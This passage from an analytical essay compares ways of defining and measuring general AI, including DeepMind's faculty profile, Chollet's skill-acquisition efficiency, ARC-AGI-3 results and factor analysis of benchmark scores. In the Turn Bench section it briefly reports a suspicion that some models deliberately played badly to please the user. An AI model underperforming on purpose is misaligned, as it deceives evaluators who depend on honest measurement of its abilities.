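Hendrycks and colleagues argue that strengths in current systems cover for missing abilities, which makes the systems look more general than they are. Their main example is memory. They count a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, as working memory. A developer can fill it with an entire codebase or the notes from last week's sessions, and the model answers as if it remembered them. But the model has stored nothing, so the developer has to supply the same material next time. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and that the method fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

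Their other example is search tools, which let a model look up facts it would otherwise make up. They think this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can update.

People use workarounds too. A doctor who looks up a dose is still competent, and a system that uses notes to complete a week's work has still completed it. Under a definition that counts tasks, this involves no illusion, which arises only when someone infers an ability from the result. A colleague who remembers everything from last Tuesday's meeting will probably remember next Tuesday's too, but a model that has read the minutes of last Tuesday's meeting will know about next Tuesday's only if someone gives it those minutes as well.

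The claim that long contexts fail after days or weeks is a separate one that engineers can test. Better note-keeping could prove it wrong without giving a model lasting memory in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues intend. That kind of memory might need a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind is more permissive about workarounds. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They argue that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest.

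Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, which takes in information from the senses
- generation, which produces speech, text, movements and computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between strategies

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

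Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Next, testers give the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperformed on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile, and Burnell and colleagues do not combine them into a single score.

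This solves the problem of the missing human baseline, but most people would not meet the resulting standard. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half. If a system beat the median in every faculty, its abilities would therefore be more even than a typical adult's.

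No one seems to have published a full profile of a real system yet, partly because the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to fill the five largest, which were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

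Google DeepMind released a different kind of test on November 24, 2026. Humanity's First Exam uses 544 prompts to check whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It addresses Burnell and colleagues' earlier concern that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. But it measures reliability and doesn't produce a profile of the ten faculties.

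The two frameworks leave out different things by design:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physical skills | Left out | Motor control included; touch and smell not covered in detail |
| Speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured separately, since it also depends on hardware |
| Creativity | No separate score | No separate score; some related abilities included |
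| Social skills | Spread across several abilities | One of the ten faculties |
| Specialist knowledge | Left out | Included under memory |
| Tendencies, such as taking risks | Left out | Left for separate tests |
| Performance in a real job | Left for separate tests | Left for separate tests |

As a result, a system could qualify as general under one framework and not the other. A system that was slow but controlled a robot well would lose points for its slowness under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework and gain none for its motor control. Burnell and colleagues would credit its motor control and record its slowness separately.

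### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Both frameworks assume that a test of some ability in people can also measure that ability in a machine. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure, and it can have this validity for people but not for machines.

Factor analysis doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it finds the ways in which people differ and so can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Almost every adult can tell what they said in a conversation from what the other person said, so IQ tests don't need to measure this ability, but a machine could lack it. A machine's abilities also don't have to go together as a person's do. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term storage, which would be extraordinary in a person. Even if AI systems' scores shared one common factor, it might not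 be the one that people's scores share.

The same question can also test different abilities in a person and a machine. One of the reading questions from Hendrycks and colleagues asks which letter is missing from "do_r". For a person, this tests spelling and word recognition. A language model receives text as whole tokens, so it may have no access to the separate letters. GPT-4 scored zero on this part of the test, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with tokens, yet it could still read and summarise a page of text. Burnell and colleagues treat this direct access to text as a form of perception with no human equivalent. They also give an example of how a pass can mislead, in which a history quiz tests a person's memory but tests search ability in a system that can use the internet.

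A winning entry in Google DeepMind's contest shows how hard these tests are to interpret. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple games meant to measure executive functions. In one, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a "critical mistake", then decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

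A psychologist who saw a person do this would reasonably suspect poor mental flexibility, but the conclusion is less certain for a model. zxsimon wondered whether some models were deliberately playing badly, perhaps to please the user, and noted that changing the prompt can raise or lower a score. Turn Bench also includes a battle game that requires both working memory and flexibility, so a loss doesn't show which one the model lacked. All five of zxsimon's human testers found the game easy, which suggests that it isn't unreasonably hard, though five people are not a representative sample.

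*Humanitas ex machina*, an unsigned essay, goes further and argues that all such taxonomies are "built on sand" because nobody knows how human intelligence works. That seems too pessimistic. Psychologists also disagree about how intelligence works, but decades of evidence show that their tests predict things such as success at work, so the tests are useful even if the theory behind them is partly wrong.

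As zxsimon points out, there is little evidence of this kind for language models. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Researchers could give many models both the planning games and several days of office work, then check whether the models that lose the games also fail at the work. Without such evidence, a loss at Turn Bench shows that a model can't reliably win a game that people find easy, but not that it lacks a general ability to plan.

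## General as learning new skills efficiently

A win at Turn Bench would be hard to interpret too. A developer could train a model on millions of rounds until it won every time, and the model might still fail at a game with slightly different rules. Some researchers therefore don't accept skill at a known task as evidence of intelligence. They consider a system general if it can learn new skills from about as little practice as a person needs.

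### How developers can buy skill

The computer scientist François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His main example is chess. In 1973 Allen Newell, an AI pioneer, listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to become champion. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them. Its engineers had learned how to build a chess computer, but little that applied beyond similar board games.

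Success at chess, like success on a law exam, is better evidence of broad ability in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a good human player must have used some broader ability to learn it, whereas engineers may have built the skill into a machine. Chollet compares a program built this way to the ink and paper of a written proof, which aren't made intelligent by the proof they record.

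Developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge, as IBM did, or through training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it makes the move stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game, even though it only looks up near matches. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

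All of this matters when people treat a high score as a sign that the system will handle tasks its developers didn't plan for, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a chess computer.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to define intelligence without naming any particular skill. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

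Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
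- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 bits and 6 bits, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/64. A specialist that got the full reward in the 6-bit environment and nothing in the 3-bit one would have a universal intelligence of about 0.016. An agent that got half the reward in each would have about 0.070, more than four times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little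 in almost every environment, even though it is bad at almost everything.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because there is no general way to calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest description of an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time, and no method can always determine whether a running program will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so a tester could only try the agent in a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on an approximation and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

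The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. If simple environments deserve less weight, the ranking of agents could change.

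A further problem for claims about human-level AI is that nobody knows a person's score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they wonder whether people would do much better than some machine learning programs.

### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, went further in a December 2025 interview, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to grasp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. But he argued that a brain is general in the sense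 that it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

According to the theorem, any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. The same is true of prediction. Suppose someone has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. If every possible continuation is equally likely, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so following the pattern is no better than tossing a coin.

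Some methods can still be better than others in the real world, where patterns often continue. As Chollet notes, the problems that arise in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. The theorem therefore rules out an intelligence that beats every other method on average over all conceivable problems, but not one that is good at a very wide range of problems that people or machines might actually face. Legg and Hutter's measure is also consistent with the theorem, since its weights favour simple environments.

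Chollet had taken a position between those of LeCun and Hassabis six years earlier. He compared the mind to the body, which evolved on the African savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Everest. The body is general in that limited sense, though it would be useless on Venus or in Jupiter's atmosphere. The mind has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They can work with shapes in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

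LeCun later said that his disagreement with Hassabis was largely about vocabulary, and he seems to be right. Both think that people are specialised to some degree, but LeCun objects to calling the human level "general". Their remaining disagreement is about limited resources. In reply to Hassabis's point about computation, LeCun said that a brain may be able to compute anything in principle and still be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related point in a comment on Daily Nous about Alan Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computer but usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. Easwaran suggested that this could make it much less intelligent. If so, being able to learn something eventually is not enough for generality, and a definition has to include how efficiently a system learns.

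### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". For human-like general intelligence, the scope is the range of tasks within human experience. He considers it a mistake to aim for generality without stating a scope. Efficiency measures how much skill a system gains, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far the final test differs from the practice.

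He measures all of these against the length of the shortest program that can do the task well. Suppose that for a new board game this program is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with knowledge equivalent to 200 of those bits, so its priors P are 0.2. Practice games supply another 300 bits, so its experience E is 0.3. The learner has to work out the remaining 500 bits for itself, because the test games contain situations that never came up in practice. The generalisation difficulty GD is therefore 0.5. For a single task and a single course of practice, Chollet's measure comes down to

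efficiency = skill × GD / (P + E)

A slower learner has to see every useful fact three times. Chollet counts information as experience as long as it is still new to the learner, so the repetitions count, and the slower learner's E is 0.9.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience, E | 0.3 | 0.9 |
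| Efficiency | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45 |

The two play equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but the quick learner is more than twice as efficient. A program with the whole solution built in would play just as well, but it would have nothing left to work out, so its GD and efficiency would both be zero.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly either, because it depends on finding the shortest programs. Chollet instead designed a test that he hoped would require skills nobody could train or program into a system in advance.

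### From still grids to games

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a set of puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle has two or more pairs of grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In a simple case, the second grid might be a copy of the first with every closed outline filled in yellow. The test-taker then sees one more starting grid and has two attempts to produce the matching grid, which can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

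The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores stayed low for years, even as language models grew, and rose sharply only in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used harder rules that often apply in several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize tested more than 400 untrained people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24%.

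By then there was evidence that models had been trained on similar puzzles, a problem Chollet had warned about. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this strongly suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, but a model might not need to see them to do well. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not the companies intended it.

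ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practising on the public games helps less.

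The roughly 500 people who set the human baseline played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and nobody played the same game twice. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

### Scoring by number of actions

A player's score on each level depends on how many actions it took. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI used, then

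level score = (h / a)²

An AI that needs 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an AI that finishes only the first four can get at most 67%, however efficient it is.

Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI can therefore do any amount of computation between moves without losing points. In Chollet's terms, the score mainly measures experience. ARC Prize tries to keep priors equal by making the games unfamiliar to everyone.

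ARC Prize originally set the human baseline for each level at the second-best player's number of actions. It explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it had switched to the median because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best players, however well someone played afterwards. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not pull an excellent player below 100% overall. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

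The human baseline of 100% is higher than an ordinary person's score. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each one. On the public games, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of these attempts that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to want a low figure, since it was explaining its own model's poor results, but the estimate is plausible given how many people didn't finish and how heavily the formula penalises extra moves.

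momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, accused the foundation of choosing its metric to guarantee high human scores and to hide any superhuman performance. The first complaint is partly right, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. The gap at launch was far too large for this to explain, though. The best model scored 0.5%, which is about a hundredth of OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The choice of baseline matters much more once a model scores 40% or 60%, because it can then be above the average person and still well short of 100%.

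### The results in 2026

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and the next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 of their games. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out how that helped them win. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the model kept this belief on the second level and never recovered.

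This last case is also a problem for efficiency scores, because a model can finish a level quickly without understanding it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model that matches a person's efficiency may not have learned the same thing. The later levels partly address this, because a wrong theory is less likely to work on several levels than on one.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some short notes, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and long records summarised instead of cut. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the average tester's 48%.

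GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal setup. In this harness, a model can keep information for later turns only by writing it in its own notes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which shows how well a model can do with the memory features its developer designed.

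Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one from The Next Web, which it later corrected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in about two months. The Provider Adapter seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, because human players could remember what they had just been thinking without having to write it down.

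With that harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording object positions, planned moves and the rules it had worked out. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

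Astra was less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's definition doesn't count money or computing power, and prices may fall quickly. But anyone who counts cost when judging whether a system learns "as efficiently as a human" would reach a different conclusion.

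ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It doesn't call Astra's result AGI, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas the real world is much more complex and open-ended. The result is strong evidence for the "as efficiently" part of the definition on one kind of task, but much weaker evidence for "any skill", which would also include learning to run a business or comfort a friend.

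Newer systems have solved nearly all of the series. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. In the foundation's annual contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winning scores announced on December 4 were 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These programs are less clearly general than Astra, because people designed them for this contest, while Astra had to come up with its own approach. For example, the entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It wasn't trained on the test games, but its instructions told it to test ideas about the rules in short bursts of moves and record what it confirmed.

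ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Such a test would be much harder to score, because counting the actions taken to finish a task requires a known end point.

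### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues don't think general intelligence requires a child's ability to learn from few examples. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they support this view by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took one.

Elisa Freschi replied in the comments that children and language models differ too much for the comparison to work. An infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, and she thinks the simplest explanation is that the infant recognises patterns while the model relies on sheer quantity. David Duffy, another commenter, agreed about the quantities but doubted that they show two fundamentally different processes.

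The chess example supports a narrower conclusion than Chen and colleagues draw from it. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the one who had learned chess faster to do better. Their chess results would not show this difference. An employer who needs a fixed set of tasks done can ignore how long the training took, especially since a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies. Learning speed becomes important when the work changes or when there are few examples to train on.

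Chollet's side can also claim too much. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. A retired judge who now learns slowly may still have excellent judgement, and few people would want a bright child to decide a case instead. Yet a strict efficiency standard could count the child as more intelligent than the judge.

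Astra complicates the argument because it presumably needed far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, yet then learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. It resembled Chen and colleagues' slow master during training, but ARC-AGI-3 tests only what it can learn afterwards, within a single game. Whether it can keep what it learns beyond one session is a separate question. Under Chollet's formula, relevant knowledge from training would count as priors, so a full assessment of Astra would have to estimate how much that knowledge helped. ARC Prize designed the games so that such knowledge would help little, but nobody has measured how much it helped Astra.

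## What scores on a set of benchmarks can show

No one can test a system on every mental task, so claims about general ability depend on an inference from a limited number of scores. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Companies and researchers therefore report a suite of benchmarks, and the argument from the suite to AGI usually goes like this:

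1. The system gets high scores on a set of benchmarks.
2. It is therefore good at the kinds of task in those benchmarks.
3. It is therefore good at most other mental tasks, including ones that nobody has tested.
4. It therefore has general ability at or above the human standard.

In the same article, Rebecca Johnson complained that the hype around GPT-6 Astra "moves far too quickly" from particular tests to an "AGI era". Every inference beyond the scores needs further evidence.

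### From a score to a skill

A score is evidence of a skill only if the system needed that skill to get it. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can let a system answer correctly without the skill. Suppose a model's training data included the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The model gets those 40 right, along with half of the other 60, and scores 70%. On new questions of the same kind, it would score about 50%. Keeping the questions private helps, but less if the developer has trained the model on close imitations of them.

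The skill may also depend on both the model and its harness, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, so a claim about the skill has to include which harness was used.

OpenAI says that Astra saturates FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which it scored 100%. These scores are good evidence that Astra can do the tasks in those benchmarks, but because the benchmarks are saturated, the scores don't show how much harder a task it could manage.

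Even with new questions and a suitable harness, a benchmark may not measure the skill it is named for. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a review by Bean and others that documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. It also cites a study by Jung and others, who ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires designed for people, then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires measure attitudes, not abilities, but the study shows that a test can give fairly consistent results for a model without predicting its behaviour.

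An average score can also hide a lot of inconsistency. Zhang and others, whose data Reynolds discusses, added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the total score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. This inconsistency matters to a user who needs an answer to one particular question rather than a good average score.

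### From tested tasks to untested ones

Even if all of those problems are solved and the scores accurately show what the system can do on the tested kinds of task, the tests may represent only some of the tasks a claim is about. Let the coverage, c, be the share of the claim's tasks that the tests represent, with each task weighted by its importance. Let s be the share of the tested part on which the system meets the human standard.

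The tested tasks that the system passes make up cs of the total. The untested tasks make up 1 − c. If the system would fail all of them, its true share is just cs, and if it would pass all of them, its true share is cs + (1 − c). Without further assumptions, then,

cs ≤ true share ≤ cs + (1 − c)

Suppose the tests represent half of all mental tasks (c = 0.5) and the system meets the human standard on 90% of that half (s = 0.9). The true share of mental tasks on which it meets the standard is then between 45% and 95%. A system at 45% can't do "most" mental tasks, even if "most" means only more than half, while one at 95% can do "almost all" of them if the threshold for that is 95%.

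The width of the range is always 1 − c, so better scores move it up without narrowing it. A perfect result on half the tasks guarantees only 50%, and guaranteeing 95% would take tests that represent at least 95% of the tasks. But if the system fails a fifth of the tested half, its true share can't exceed 90%, even if it can do every untested task. A suite can therefore refute a claim to almost universal ability much more easily than it can prove one.

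s depends on how a system scores relative to people, so it is not the average benchmark score. A system that answers 60% of the questions correctly meets the standard if people get 50% right, while one that scores 96% falls short if people score 99%. Calculating s requires human results on the same tasks under comparable conditions, which many benchmarks lack.

Random sampling, the method opinion polls use, would narrow the range with the least testing. If testers drew 100 tasks at random from a complete weighted list of mental tasks and the system passed 90, its true pass rate on the whole list would be between about 83% and 94% with 95% confidence, even if the list were vastly longer than the sample. But no such list exists, and benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are short, cheap to run and easy to grade. A system could be much worse at long tasks with no clear right answer,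 and a suite of short ones wouldn't show it.

Another way is to argue that the system can't be too bad at the untested tasks. If it would pass at least 60% of them, and no more than the 90% it passes on the tested ones, its true share is between 75% and 90%. This argument needs evidence that skills transfer to tasks unlike those in training. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives some. Models had improved at puzzles from a game Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers probably hadn't trained them on it. Models also did nearly as well at writing large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest real transfer, but to fairly similar tasks. Epoch AI is less sure about transfer to tasks further from the training data, especially where answers are hard to check.

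### Looking for a common factor

The range would shrink much more if a single ability explained all the scores, because results on the tested tasks would then predict results on the rest. Researchers look for such an ability with the statistical methods that psychologists use to study people, treating each AI model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

They first calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, then finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the amount by which the models' scores differ. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, this first component accounts for a share of the variance equal to

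(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair among five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in standardized scores. With a correlation of 0.9, it explains 92%. Five unrelated benchmarks would still give 20%, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%.

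The largest of these studies is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They found positive correlations between the tests and a strong general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The four abilities didn't separate as expected, and specialist knowledge merged with reading and writing.

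The 591 models are less independent than 591 people would be. Ilić and Gignac's last filter removed models with the same size and similar names, so two descendants of one model could both remain if their names were different. The labels on the tests are also debatable. In HellaSwag, which is labelled a reasoning test, a model is given a description of a situation, such as a dog trying to avoid a bath, and must choose which of four sentences comes next. A model trained on millions of stories may pick out the most likely sentence without much reasoning.

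Krakauer used far fewer models but followed them over time. His data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU (a broad exam), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these results. To check whether this was due to chance, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and repeated the analysis. The first component was far larger in the real data than in the shuffled data, but the second was not.

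He also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance due to the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained larger models on more data, and later began to specialise in reasoning, code or tool use. This is plausible, but the 64% figure is weak evidence for it, because correlations among only four models can change drastically when one model is added. Krakauer himself says that the data can't confirm a second factor. Saturation could also explain some of the fall. Once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, the differences between them are small and partly random, so their scores on it correlate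 less with their scores on other benchmarks.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, for instance between knowledge and coding. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations became negative. Removing that component would produce most of this effect whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation between benchmarks roughly −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The individual correlations are more interesting, because competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (+0.59), while school mathematics and GPQA Diamond had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

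Epoch AI has the widest range of tests. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts the model's scores on 39 benchmarks very well. Epoch AI also found a smaller second dimension, which it named "Claudiness". In a related analysis, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A correlation of 0.68 is high, but it leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other.

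Studies differ in how many factors they find. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and others found in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models. This weakens any claim that the statistics show the structure of machine intelligence, though the positive correlations seem solid.

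### Shared ability or shared investment

Benchmark scores could rise together without any general ability behind them. Rich schools tend to have better orchestras, football teams and laboratories than poor ones, so the quality of all three is correlated across schools, even though new violins would not improve the football team. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies may similarly work on each domain more or less separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure that every new model improves in all of them.

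Comparing models released at different times makes the correlations look stronger, because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that this inflates the figures for benchmarks with sparse data spread over a long period. Krakauer tried to correct for it by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive, so release dates alone don't explain the general factor.

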